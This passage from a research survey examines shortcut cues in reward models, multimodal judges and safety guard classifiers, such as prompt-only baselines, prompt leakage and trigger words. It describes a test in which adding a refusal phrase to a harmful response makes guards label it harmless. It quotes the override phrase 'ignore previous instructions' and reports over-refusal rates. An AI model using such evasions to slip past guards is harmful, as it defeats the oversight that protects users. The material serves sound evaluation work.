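Recognising a random prompt is easy because the response is usually about something else. In *RMGAP* (2026), Zhou and Li built a harder test in which all the responses are on topic. For each task, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, conciseness, technical level, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote four new prompts, each best answered by a different response. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition, and another asks for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers.

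A scorer that ignores the prompt must rank the four responses in the same order every time, whether it ranks them by length or any other feature. Each pair of responses appears with both possible labels, so the scorer gets exactly 50% of pairs right. Its top-ranked response is correct for exactly one prompt in four, so it scores 25% when picking the best of four.

Among the 24 reward models Zhou and Li tested, the highest pairwise accuracy was 70.0%, and the highest score for picking one response from four was 49.3%. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested several of the same models, including the three in the table below.

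| Reward model | Drop under random prompts (standard deviations) | Own prompt beats four random ones | RMGAP, pairs | RMGAP, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.2 | 99% | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 3.3 | 99% | 67.3% | 45.3% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 1.1 | 88% | 62.7% | 39.3% |

All three do better than a scorer could without the prompt, so they use it to some extent. But a model that almost always detects an unrelated prompt may still choose the wrong response for half the prompts in RMGAP.

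Paraphrases also seem to have a larger effect on this benchmark. The Skywork model gave the four responses the same ranking under all three phrasings of a request in only 58% of cases. This is consistent with the small effect on HelpSteer2 scores, because a slight change in score can reverse the order of two nearly tied responses. Since language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, the benchmark may not represent the preferences real users express.

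In an earlier experiment with a similar reversal, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, 2024) collected pairs for which the preference was clear only with an added context. For an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one context called for nutritional and historical facts and another for the economic effects on the food industry. A reward model built on Mistral 7B agreed with the labels 51.0% of the time without the context and 86.7% with it. Further training on such pairs raised the second figure to 98.5%, so the original model had the necessary information but did not use it fully.

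Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write the data and deliberately made the preference easy to judge once the context was known. On RewardBench, where the original labels did not depend on an added context, adding one raised accuracy only from 81.8% to 83.3%. Every condition included the prompt, so none of these figures measures how well a reward model does without it.

### Judges that see an image but hardly use it

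Vision-language models can also judge answers to questions about pictures. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) measured how often such judges agreed with human preferences, with and without the images. Removing the images lowered GPT-4o's accuracy only from 66.5% to 65.5% on MLLM-as-a-Judge, a benchmark of answer pairs. Across six judges and two benchmarks, having the image never improved accuracy by more than about four points.

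The judges mostly favoured the more informative answer, meaning the one with more explanation, facts or context. To identify the more informative answer, Zou and colleagues showed GPT-4o the question and both answers without the image and told it to disregard correctness. People had preferred the more informative answer in 68% of the pairs, so always choosing it would score slightly higher than GPT-4o did with the image.

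| Pairs from MLLM-as-a-Judge | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|
| People preferred the more informative answer | 85.3% |
| People preferred the less informative answer | 26.3% |
| All pairs | 66.5% |

Zou and colleagues then balanced the benchmark by discarding pairs until people preferred the more informative answer exactly half the time. Judges that had scored over 65% dropped to about 55%. Longer answers tend to be more informative, but length explains only part of the problem. When both answers were about equally long, the gap in GPT-4o's accuracy between the two kinds of pair shrank from 59 points to 45.

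Misreading the image is not the main explanation either. In one example, the question asks for a park's name, which the image doesn't show. When asked directly, the judge correctly replied that the name was unknown, yet it preferred an answer that invented one. Zou and colleagues therefore had judges correct both answers against the image, merge the corrected versions into a reference, and compare the original answers with that reference. This raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy to 75.8%. Where people had preferred the less informative answer, its accuracy rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

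## Predicting response harm from the prompt alone

Many guardrails read only the prompt and can reject it before the model writes anything. Mishra and colleagues argue that this blocks many harmless answers, because one model may refuse a prompt that leads another to write something harmful. Their corpus makes it possible to test this because it contains seven models' responses to the same 6,000 prompts. Three Gemma, two Llama and two Qwen models produced its 41,944 prompt-response pairs, 3.66% of which are harmful.

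A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, labelled each pair by deciding whether the response complied with a malicious intent. Mishra and colleagues dropped 56 pairs for which it gave no clear answer. Two people then labelled 150 pairs from each model, 1,050 in all. Gemini agreed with one of them on 95.4% of pairs and with the other on 92.6%, and the two people agreed with each other on 92.6%. But one annotator marked 161 responses as harmful and the other 103, while Gemini marked 163. If the annotator who marked 103 had labelled the whole corpus, about a third fewer responses might have been labelled harmful.

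The judge found harm in 15.5% of the checked pairs, about four times the rate in the corpus. The sample must therefore contain many more harmful responses than a random draw would. This makes it a better test of the harmful labels, but the agreement rates do not apply directly to the full corpus.

The prompts came with their own labels, and 53% were malicious. These labels matched the response labels on 50.46% of pairs (Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.06). This low agreement doesn't show that the prompt contains little information about response harm, because it was close to the maximum possible. Only 3.66% of responses were harmful, so at least 49.3% of pairs had to disagree and at most 50.7% could agree.

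The same totals imply that at least 95% of the harmful responses followed malicious prompts. About 7% of the responses to malicious prompts were harmful, compared with at most 0.4% of the responses to benign ones. A benign prompt label therefore predicts a harmless response much more reliably than a malicious label predicts a harmful one.

### Scores with the response withheld

The table gives the full scores from Mishra and colleagues' withholding test, in which five classifiers fine-tuned on complete prompt-response pairs were tested on the prompt alone. DeBERTa-v3 and Prompt-Guard-2 are small detectors of malicious prompts, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 are language models trained as guards, and LAYA is a small decision model. A random scorer would get an AUPRC of about 0.036.

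| Fine-tuned classifier | AUPRC without the response | AUPRC with it | Precision without the response | Precision with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 | 0.465 | 0.644 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 | 0.459 | 0.613 |
| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 | 0.490 | 0.576 |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 | 0.478 | 0.603 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 | 0.071 | 0.749 |

Four of the classifiers ranked the pairs far better than chance from the prompt alone, although more than half of their positive predictions were false. Adding the response raised their AUPRC by 0.19 to 0.31. Most of this gain came from the early part of the response. The five classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their full-response AUPRC with only the first 30% of each response.

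Every classifier was trained on complete pairs, so its score without the response is only a lower bound on how well the prompt predicts the label. LAYA's 0.510, for example, shows that the prompts contain enough information to reach about that score. A classifier trained on prompts alone might score higher, because training on complete pairs does little to reinforce a weak cue in the prompt if the response already determines the label.

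Llama Guard's 0.052 does not lower this bound, since the other four classifiers detected much more signal in the same prompts. The result also doesn't prove that Llama Guard ignores prompts, because a guard may use the prompt to interpret the response, for example to work out what "Yes, that would work" refers to, without being able to score a prompt usefully by itself. Llama Guard also flagged almost every pair when the response was missing and the threshold stayed at its full-response setting, which looks more like an effect of unfamiliar input than of the prompts' content. Mishra and colleagues suggest that Llama Guard relies more on the response because its developers built it to read both the prompt and the response.

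The missing experiment is to train the same five classifiers on the prompts alone, using the same 5,000 training prompts and the same search over ways of handling rare harm, and test them on the same 1,000 prompts. Since each prompt has seven labels, the training target could be the share of models that responded harmfully. Training a set of classifiers on responses alone would complete the comparison. If 8.5% of the test prompts produced any harm, as in the whole corpus, that is only about 85 prompts, so the confidence intervals should be computed by resampling prompts.

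### What seven models do to the prompt's signal

Even a perfect prompt-only predictor, given how many of the seven models responded harmfully to each prompt but not which ones, could not reach both full precision and full recall. At least one model responded harmfully to 509 prompts. Flagging every response to those prompts would catch all the harmful responses, but only 43% of the flagged responses (1,535 of 3,563) would be harmful. Leaving out the 159 prompts on which exactly one model responded harmfully would raise precision to 56% and lower recall to 90%.

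When given the response, Llama Guard reached 75% precision at 88% recall on the test prompts. If those prompts resemble the rest, no prompt-only predictor could come close to that, so Llama Guard must be using the response. The other four classifiers had AUPRCs of 0.65 to 0.71 with the full input. A perfect prompt-only predictor would score between 0.6 and 0.8, depending on how the failures were spread over the remaining prompts, so the four classifiers' scores alone do not prove that reading the response was necessary.

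Using several models lowers the highest accuracy a prompt-only baseline can reach, because responses to the same prompt can then have different labels. On 43 prompts, all three Gemma models responded harmfully and none of the other four did. In a dataset of Gemma's responses alone, a prompt-only baseline could label every response to these prompts correctly. With all seven models included, the best it can do is answer "harmless" and be right on four of the seven responses to each prompt. A baseline also given the model's name could get all seven right. An auditor should test that baseline too, because harm rates ranged from 1.5% for the larger Qwen model to 6.2% for the largest Gemma model.

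A prompt-only classifier can score well on a dataset that pairs harmful prompts mostly with harmful responses. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 harmful prompts, 950 of them with a harmful response, and 1,000 harmless prompts, all with harmless responses. Predicting harm whenever the prompt is harmful would be 97.5% accurate. If the developers then added a harmless refusal to every harmful prompt, the best prompt-only accuracy would fall to 68.3%, the same as always answering "harmless".

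### Prompt-only ceilings in other safety datasets

WildGuardMix, the dataset behind the WildGuard model, has nearly this design. *WildGuard* reports that language models wrote one refusal and one compliant response for each of 17,821 synthetic prompts, following an added instruction to refuse or comply. According to the label counts in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, harmful prompts have 10,651 refusals, all harmless, and 10,635 compliant responses, of which 8,341 are harmful. A harmful prompt therefore typically has either one harmful response out of two or none, so "harmless" is correct at least as often as "harmful". Always answering "harmless" thus achieves the best prompt-only accuracy on these responses, about 61%.

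Other datasets fix the mix of labels for each prompt. One test in *WildGuard* used 1,000 prompts from the SafeRLHF dataset, each with one safe and one unsafe response. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gave each harmful prompt four harmful responses and eight harmless ones, some safe and others irrelevant or useless, and checked whether automatic judges scored the harmful responses higher. A judge that saw only the prompt would have to give all twelve responses the same score.

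The published counts for *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) give only a range for the highest accuracy a prompt-only predictor could reach. The smaller version of the dataset has 7,774 prompts from attempts to provoke harmful replies and 30,207 responses, all written by Alpaca-7B. Annotators marked 57.3% of the responses unsafe. Three-quarters of the prompts have exactly three responses, which cannot split evenly between two labels, so the best prompt-only predictor would be right about at least two of them. For the remaining prompts, it would be right at least half the time. Its overall accuracy would therefore be at least 60%, and could be close to 100% if responses to the same prompt nearly always shared a label.

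| Dataset | Responses per prompt | Always giving the more common label | Best prompt-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF test subset | One safe, one unsafe | 50% | 50% |
| WildGuardMix, harmful prompts | Usually one refusal, one compliant | 61% | 61% |
| HarmMetric Eval | Four harmful, eight harmless | 67% | 67% |
| BeaverTails, smaller version | Mostly three, from one model | 57% | 60% to 100% |
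| Mishra and colleagues | Seven, from seven models | 96.3% | 97.2% to 98.4% |

Grouping the released labels by prompt would narrow the range for BeaverTails. The larger version has 333,963 annotations of 99,734 distinct prompt-response pairs, so an auditor would have to merge repeated annotations first. Annotators agreed on whether a pair was safe 81.7% of the time, and without merging, their disagreements about a single response would look like differences between responses and make the ceiling seem too low.

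The ceiling for PKU-SafeRLHF, a later dataset from the same group, also depends on label counts that its paper does not give. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, collected about six responses for each of 44,600 prompts. To vary the responses, they generated ten candidates, kept the three least similar to an initial response, and chose among those that were not garbled. This probably lowers the ceiling, since a refusal and a compliant response tend to be dissimilar, but two dissimilar responses can both be harmful. A safety classifier trained on the dataset was 93% accurate. Without the ceiling or a prompt-only baseline, it is hard to know how much of that accuracy required reading the response.

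A prompt can carry information about response harm even when no prompt-only baseline can be more accurate than a constant answer. In WildGuardMix, 39% of the responses to harmful prompts are harmful. If none of the responses to harmless prompts were harmful, the rate over the whole training set would be 22%. A prompt-only baseline could then rank pairs with harmful prompts above the others, even though "harmless" would still be its best guess for every pair. Training on this data may therefore make a guard model more likely to label a response harmful when the prompt looks harmful.

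### Using prompt severity to trigger a review

In a Microsoft study, *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) measured what happens when a harmful prompt triggers a review of the response. Trained annotators wrote 1,250 prompts covering hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The researchers sent each prompt to either GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with content filters switched off. Annotators rated the severity of the prompt and the response separately, from 0 (safe) to 3 (high).

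Responses were less severe than their prompts in 61% of pairs, equally severe in 36% and more severe in 3%. Across the 1,250 pairs, 854 prompts and 141 responses had a severity of at least 1. Reviewing the responses to those 854 prompts would catch 109 of the 141 harmful responses, a recall of 0.773. Precision would be 0.128 (109 of 854), only slightly above the 0.113 expected from reviewing responses at random.

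| | Harmful response | Safe response |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | 109 | 745 |
| Safe prompt | 32 | 364 |

Harmful responses followed 12.8% of the harmful prompts and 8.1% of the safe ones, a much smaller difference than in Mishra and colleagues' corpus. Different definitions of harm probably explain much of this. Mishra and colleagues' judge looked for compliance with a malicious intent, which a benign prompt rarely has, whereas the Microsoft annotators rated the content itself. For example, one prompt states that the thumbscrew is a torture instrument from early modern Europe. The response explains how the device crushed fingers and broke bones, and the annotators rated it 2 for violence. Of the 32 harmful responses to safe prompts, 29 had a severity of 1, and none had a severity of 3.

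The precision and recall come from a simple rule, and a trained prompt-only baseline could exceed them. It could learn, for instance, that questions about historical torture tend to produce violent detail. It could also use the prompt's category, since the response remained harmful in the same category for 24.9% of sexual prompts but only 7.3% of hateful ones. The best performance possible from the prompt alone is unknown because each prompt has only one response.

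Hu and colleagues also ran 600 public prompts through six models. For Grok 4, 27.0% of the responses to harmful prompts were harmful, compared with 14.0% of the responses to safe ones. For gpt-oss-120b, the rate was slightly lower for harmful prompts (7.4%) than for safe ones (8.6%). This suggests that the value of a prompt-based trigger depends on which model is responding, but the evidence is weak because GPT-5 labeled the responses. On the original pairs, human ratings agreed with only 23% of the harmful labels GPT-5 gave to responses, compared with 82% of those it gave to prompts.

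### Changing the prompt while the response stays the same

Another way to study a finished guard model is to keep the response fixed and change the prompt. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one, and asked eight guard models to classify the response both times. Only the prompt changed, so any rise in unsafe verdicts came from the prompt, an effect they call prompt leakage.

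| Guard model | Rise in share of unsafe verdicts | Rise in average probability of "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 42.4 points | 38.6 points |
| WildGuard | 30.8 points | 29.2 points |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.8 points | 20.6 points |
| Granite Guardian | 14.0 points | 12.2 points |
| Llama Guard 4 | 13.2 points | 13.8 points |
| LLaDA-Guard | 6.0 points | 9.9 points |
| NemoGuard | 0.4 points | 1.9 points |
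| ShieldGemma | 0.0 points | 0.8 points |

When a response was present, an unsafe prompt made the released Llama Guard 3 considerably more likely to call that response unsafe. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 0.037 on Mishra and colleagues' prompts alone, about the same as guessing, but that score does not prove that it ignores prompts.

Most prompts with responses in WildGuard's training data had both a refusal and a compliant response, but this did not prevent leakage. One reason may be that harmful prompts and harmful responses are associated overall in the data. Another may be that WildGuard generates its verdict on the prompt before its verdict on the response, so the first can influence the second.

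LLaDA-Guard, the model that Lek and colleagues propose, reaches its verdict differently. It hides some of the words in the response and measures how well it can restore them, once on the assumption that the label is "safe" and once on the assumption that it is "unsafe". The better reconstruction decides the verdict. Write *x* for the prompt, *y* for the response and *h* for the label. Bayes' rule gives

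P(*h* | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*y* | *x*, *h*) · P(*x* | *h*) · P(*h*).

An ordinary guard learns the left-hand side directly, which includes P(*x* | *h*), the evidence from the prompt alone. A prompt-only baseline measures how useful that evidence is. LLaDA-Guard's response score uses only P(*y* | *x*, *h*), so the prompt can help it interpret the response but should not count as evidence of harm by itself. Its low leakage fits this explanation. However, the comparison with WildGuard is not controlled, because the two models also differ in their underlying language model and much of their training data.

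NemoGuard and ShieldGemma use separate templates for classifying prompts and responses, which Lek and colleagues say avoids leakage by design. But a guard that rarely flags anything would also show little leakage. On BeaverTails, the three sizes of ShieldGemma had F1 scores of 25%, 69% and 29%, compared with 82% for LLaDA-Guard. An auditor should therefore report both leakage and the share of harmful responses the guard flags.

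The test also assumes that each response is safe under both prompts. A banana bread recipe would be safe under both, but "Yes, that dose is safe" could become dangerous if the question changed. Under the BeaverTails labelling rule, annotators judge the question and answer as a whole, so a guard that follows this rule should change its verdict on some responses when the prompt changes.

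## Refusal phrases and alarming words in safety data

In some safety datasets, knowing whether a response refuses is nearly enough to predict its response-harm label. *When Refusal Looks Safe* counted four kinds of response to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix and GR-Train, the training sets for the guard models WildGuard and GuardReasoner.

| Response to a harmful prompt | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
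|---|---|---|
| Refuses, labelled harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refuses, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Complies, labelled harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Complies, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Total | 21,286 | 43,074 |

A rule that labels every refusal harmless and every other response harmful would be right about 18,992 WildGuardMix responses, or 89.2%, compared with 60.8% for always answering "harmless". On GR-Train it would be right about 40,127 responses, or 93.2%, compared with 52.2% for always answering "harmless". Its only errors on WildGuardMix are compliant, harmless responses that it labels harmful. Knowing whether a response refuses removes 0.59 of the 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the WildGuardMix label.

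The rule performs this well only because every prompt in the table is harmful. WildGuard's training set contains about 16,700 other responses, nearly all to harmless prompts, and roughly half of them comply. If all of them are harmless, the rule would wrongly flag about 8,300. Its accuracy on the whole set would fall to 72%, below the 78% for always answering "harmless". A baseline that also had the prompt-harm label could answer "harmful" only when the response complied with a harmful prompt, and would be 94% accurate.

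These figures also depend on the baseline knowing which responses are refusals. A baseline that searches for stock phrases would make more mistakes. *WildGuard* tested a fixed list of refusal keywords on deliberately tricky responses. The list reached an F1 of 71.0 at detecting refusals, compared with 98.1 for GPT-4.

GR-Train is not an independent second case. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that 86,759 of its 127,544 examples come from WildGuard's training set. If GR-Train includes all of WildGuardMix's refusals of harmful prompts, its 114 harmful refusals are all among the roughly 9,100 refusals from other sources, a rate of 1.3%. The pattern is therefore slightly weaker outside WildGuardMix, but still very strong.

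### Where the missing examples went

Every label in the table could be correct, because the gap comes from how developers collect responses. They need both safe and unsafe responses to harmful prompts, and the easy way to get them is to take the safe ones from models trained to refuse and the unsafe ones from models without that training. Models of either kind rarely write a response that refuses and then gives the harmful information anyway.

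WildGuardMix was built in a similar way, with an instruction to refuse or comply added to each prompt. GPT-4 then labelled the results, and the researchers recategorised any response that did not match its instruction. An early classifier performed poorly on complicated responses, such as compliant answers full of warnings, so the researchers had GPT-4 write 2,334 more. But most of these answered harmless prompts, so they could not supply the missing harmful refusals.

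The labeller may have contributed too. In a check of 500 examples, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human annotators on 95% of refusal labels but only 82% of response-harm labels. Given that disagreement about harm, it is a little surprising that GPT-4 labelled none of the 10,651 refusals harmful. It may have labelled responses harmless simply because they were refusals. People could relabel a few hundred of the refusals to check whether some contain harmful material.

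### Whether guard models rely on refusal phrases

*When Refusal Looks Safe* tested whether a guard model relies on refusal phrases, using the 282 harmful responses in WildGuard's human-labelled test set. The researchers added a short refusal to each response and left the rest unchanged, so the correct label was still "harmful". They tried three refusal phrases and counted a response as a failure if any of them changed the guard's verdict from harmful to harmless.

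WildGuard caught only 67.38% of the harmful responses before the researchers added refusals to them. The refusals made it miss more than half of those it had caught, or 37.72% of all the harmful responses. When the researchers added neutral sentences instead, that last figure was 0.71%.

The neutral sentences are a necessary control because any added text can change a verdict, particularly when the guard was already close to its threshold. The measure also counts changes in only one direction and gives each response three chances to fail, so random changes would push it above zero. Two guards trained on Aegis2, a safety dataset with more varied safe responses, had failure rates of 5.57% and 4.93% with refusal phrases, and 5.28% and 3.55% with neutral text. Most of their apparent reliance on refusal phrases is therefore probably a general sensitivity to added text. Without the control, an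 auditor might attribute all of it to the refusal phrases.

The guards trained on WildGuardMix and GR-Train all had larger gaps between refusals and neutral text than the Aegis2 guards. This fits the idea that the missing examples caused the reliance, but does not prove it, because the guards also differ in their underlying language models, sizes, training methods and other training data. Some guards with undisclosed training data also rely on refusal phrases.

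The way Aegis2 differs also doesn't quite fit the explanation. Its developers added 5,200 synthetic responses that stay safe in various ways, such as by explaining the danger or offering a different kind of help. These teach a guard that a safe response need not be a refusal, but not that a refusal can be harmful. The study counted refusals only in WildGuardMix and GR-Train, so it is unclear how strongly refusals predict the label in Aegis2.

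A causal test would be to train two copies of the same model on WildGuardMix, but replace some of the ordinary harmful responses in one copy's data with harmful responses that contain a refusal. If only the other copy relied on refusals, the lack of such examples in its data would be the likely cause.

Five of the guards also output a separate verdict on whether the response refused. When a refusal phrase changed the harm verdict, the refusal verdict changed too in only 19% to 66% of cases, depending on the guard. In the other cases, the guard judged the response harmless without reclassifying it as a refusal, which suggests that the phrase did not simply cause the guard to misclassify the whole response as a refusal.

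### Switching off the parts that respond to the phrase

*When Refusal Looks Safe* also tested a repair that needs no new training data and leaves the guard's remaining weights unchanged. It attaches an on/off switch to each attention head and each neuron in the guard's feed-forward layers. The researchers collected up to 300 cases in which a refusal phrase had changed a correct verdict, and 150 ordinary examples whose outputs they wanted to keep. An optimiser then looked for a small set of components that reproduced the mistakes, while the remaining components still gave the original answers. The researchers permanently switched off the small set.

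They applied this to seven guards, leaving out the two Aegis2 guards because those had little to repair. The average failure rate fell from 16.39% to 3.44% on WildGuard's test set and from 17.00% to 4.00% on BeaverTails, which they had not used to choose the components.

Average F1 on unedited responses fell only slightly, from 75.26% to 74.96%. But average recall rose from 71.63% to 76.70%, so precision must have fallen, from roughly 79% to 73% based on the averages. The change was larger for the smaller version of Llama Guard 3, whose published scores imply that false alarms rose from about 80 to about 170 among the 1,406 harmless responses in the test set.

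Part of the improvement may therefore come from the guards becoming more likely to label anything harmful. Repeating the neutral-text test on the repaired guards, with thresholds set so that each flags as many responses as before, would help separate this effect from reduced reliance on refusals. The five guards that report refusals separately still recognise them almost as well as before, with average F1 falling from 87.06% to 86.58%.

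### Alarming words and near-duplicates in harmful prompts

Harmful prompts also have stock wording. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) identified the most frequent words and two- and three-word phrases in the combined text of AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests that researchers often use to test whether language models refuse. Alarming words such as "steal" and "hack" were unusually common, often inside the same few phrases, and many requests included explicit statements of bad intent.

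To measure repetition, Golchin and Wetter converted each request to a vector with a sentence-embedding model and compared every pair. They counted a request as a duplicate if its similarity to any other exceeded a threshold. They did the same with equally large samples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At a threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of the mathematics problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with 16% duplicates compared with 3.5% in its GSM8K sample.

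Over 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests had a near-identical partner at a similarity threshold of 0.95. When Golchin and Wetter kept one request from each group of duplicates at a threshold of 0.9, 207 remained. If a model treats near-duplicates alike, a refusal rate measured on AdvBench is only about as precise as one measured on 207 separate requests, so its confidence interval should be about 1.6 times as wide as the usual formula gives for 520.

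The comparison with mathematics problems has limits, since even in a carefully made collection, requests for harmful help may share more phrasing than word problems do. Alarming words are also not necessarily artifacts. A request for help with a theft will often mention stealing, and a classifier should take that into account. But a model that refuses whenever it sees such words could score well on these benchmarks, so a high refusal rate may overstate how safe the model is.

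Neither collection has harmless requests for comparison, so the words cannot predict a label within it. They become a cue when someone adds harmless prompts from another source to train or test a classifier. Ordinary questions about cooking or travel rarely mention hacking, so vocabulary alone would separate the two groups. The one-sided collections in Fomin's study of malicious prompts have the same problem. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes one way to avoid it by pairing each kind of harmful prompt with harmless ones on the same topic and in similar words.

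### Harmless prompts rejected because of their words

A classifier that relies on alarming words will also reject harmless prompts that contain them. For example, it may reject "How do I kill a Python process?" or a student's question about what "ignore previous instructions" means. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, measured these false alarms in five filters that screen prompts for injection attacks, using 3,978 ordinary harmless prompts and 113 harmless prompts that contained words common in attacks. They then removed those words from the 113 prompts and ran the filters again.

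| Filter | Ordinary harmless prompts rejected | Harmless prompts with trigger words rejected | Same prompts rejected after removing the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Li and colleagues report that a single trigger word raises false refusals by up to 50%. That figure appears to come from LakeraGuard, whose rejection rate was 49 percentage points higher on prompts with trigger words than on ordinary prompts. But the two sets contain different prompts, which may also differ in topic and style. When the researchers removed only the trigger words, LakeraGuard's rejection rate fell by just 11 points, so most of its extra rejections had some other cause. ProtectAIv2 relied on the words much more, since removing them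 lowered its rejection rate by 30 points.

With only 113 prompts, small differences mean little. Deepset's drop of 0.9 points corresponds to a single prompt. Deepset and FMOPS also rejected about two thirds of ordinary harmless prompts, which would make them impractical as filters whatever words they respond to.

Li and colleagues also tested language models trained to resist injection attacks, and the results were less consistent. Llama 3 rejected 7.1% of the prompts with trigger words before this training and 12.4% or 15.9% afterwards, depending on the training method. For Mistral, one method raised the rate from 2.7% to 15.0%, and the other lowered it to zero.

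Earlier work had found signs of the same problem in chat models. *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (2024) reported that models paid similar attention to alarming words in safe and unsafe sentences.

### Stock refusals in training can cause false refusals

A controlled experiment links refusal phrases in training data to refusals of harmless prompts. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) started with 256 harmful requests, each paired with a response that opened with a stock refusal and then explained the reason. They made a second version of the data by deleting only the stock refusals. Then they trained copies of the same language models on each version, mixed with the same 1,024 ordinary instructions.

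The table shows how often the models answered harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The prompts come from XSTest, a benchmark for false refusals.

| Training responses | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 56% |
| Stock refusal and explanation | 39% | 49% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 75% |

Kim and Kim argue that stock refusals encourage models to rely on superficial features of the prompt. A stock refusal is the same whatever the user asked, so a model can learn when to produce it from any feature that harmful prompts share, including their vocabulary. A specific explanation requires more attention to the request. In another comparison that supports this argument, models trained on explanations that named the requested action answered 80% and 83% of the harmless prompts, while models trained on vaguer explanations answered 66% and 69%.

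Unlike the comparison between guard models, this experiment held the model, the requests and most of the training text constant, so it is much better evidence of a cause. However, it tested models that write responses, and a classifier trained on the same data might behave differently.

Removing the stock refusals may also have made the models slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests. On two sets of such requests, the models complied with 0% to 2% when trained on both stock refusals and explanations, and with 2% to 6% when trained on explanations alone. One of the sets, AdvBench, is a weak test because it is repetitive. On four benchmarks of more adversarial requests, the average rates of harmful compliance were almost identical for the two kinds of training.

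### "Harmless" responses that do not help

Preference data can also reward unhelpful answers. HH-RLHF (the Helpful and Harmless dataset) has a helpful portion with ordinary requests and a harmless portion with attempts to provoke harmful replies. In the harmless portion, crowd workers had to identify the more harmful of two responses and ignore everything else, so the chosen response is the less harmful one.

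Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the conversations that crowd workers had chosen as less harmful. They classed only 11.8% as acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained the problem with the request. In 44.5%, the model avoided harm by failing, for example by misunderstanding the question, repeating it or producing nonsense. The other 43.7% were harmful, and the crowd workers had chosen them because the alternative was worse.

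These categories involve a lot of judgement. When the researchers labelled 400 conversations twice, the totals barely changed, but agreement on individual conversations was moderate (Cohen's κ of 0.50). The audit covers only the chosen responses. To know whether unhelpfulness is a cue, an auditor would need the same counts for the rejected responses. If 44.5% of those were unhelpful too, a baseline could not use unhelpfulness to identify the chosen response.

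The problem seems less severe in BeaverTails than in HH-RLHF, although about 45% of the preferred responses in BeaverTails were also harmful. A classifier trained on the researchers' labels marked 19% of the harmless BeaverTails conversations as unhelpful, compared with 79% in HH-RLHF based on the manual labels. The classifier was only about 80% accurate on unhelpful responses, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

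Chehbouni and colleagues then trained three older language models on the helpful portion alone or on the full dataset, and tested them on XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts.

| Model | Safe prompts refused, helpful portion only | Safe prompts refused, full dataset | Unsafe prompts refused, full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16.0% | 44.2% |
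| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26.0% | 62.5% |

Adding the harmless portion made the models refuse many more unsafe prompts, but they also refused between a sixth and a third of the safe ones. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's responses after training on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpful portion. The training began by having the models imitate the chosen responses, so they could have learned to give non-answers even if the rejected responses contained just as many.

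Some of these refusals may be apologies for not understanding the question, because the researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". An unhelpful response to an unsafe prompt could therefore count as a safety success.

The social groups named in a prompt also affected whether the model refused. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless portion of the dataset, while "old" and "young" appear more often in the helpful portion. Chehbouni and colleagues inserted the names of different groups into the same safe prompts. GPT-2, trained on the full dataset, refused 92% of the versions that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but 30% of those about young people and 20% of those about older people.

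The researchers also removed every training example whose prompt contained one of 50 such terms. Refusals of XSTest's safe prompts fell from 33.7% to 23.2% for GPT-2 and from 26.0% to 21.4% for OPT, but rose slightly for Pythia, from 16.0% to 17.2%. Group names therefore seem to explain some, but not most, of the false refusals.

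## When the baseline finds nothing: cues spread across parts and cues nobody listed

A partial-input baseline can score at chance because a cue lies partly or wholly outside the part of the input it is given. Feng and colleagues altered SNLI to show how strong such a cue can be. They made three copies of every example, labeled them entailment, neutral and contradiction, and replaced each copy's premise with the name of its label. A hypothesis-only baseline cannot exceed one-third accuracy on this data, because every hypothesis appears equally often under all three labels. A model that also uses the premise can get every example right by copying the label from it.

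A premise-only baseline would detect that trick, so they also built a version that neither a premise-only nor a hypothesis-only baseline can detect. They added one code word to each premise (A, C or E) and one to each hypothesis (B, D or F), and the combination determined the label.

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
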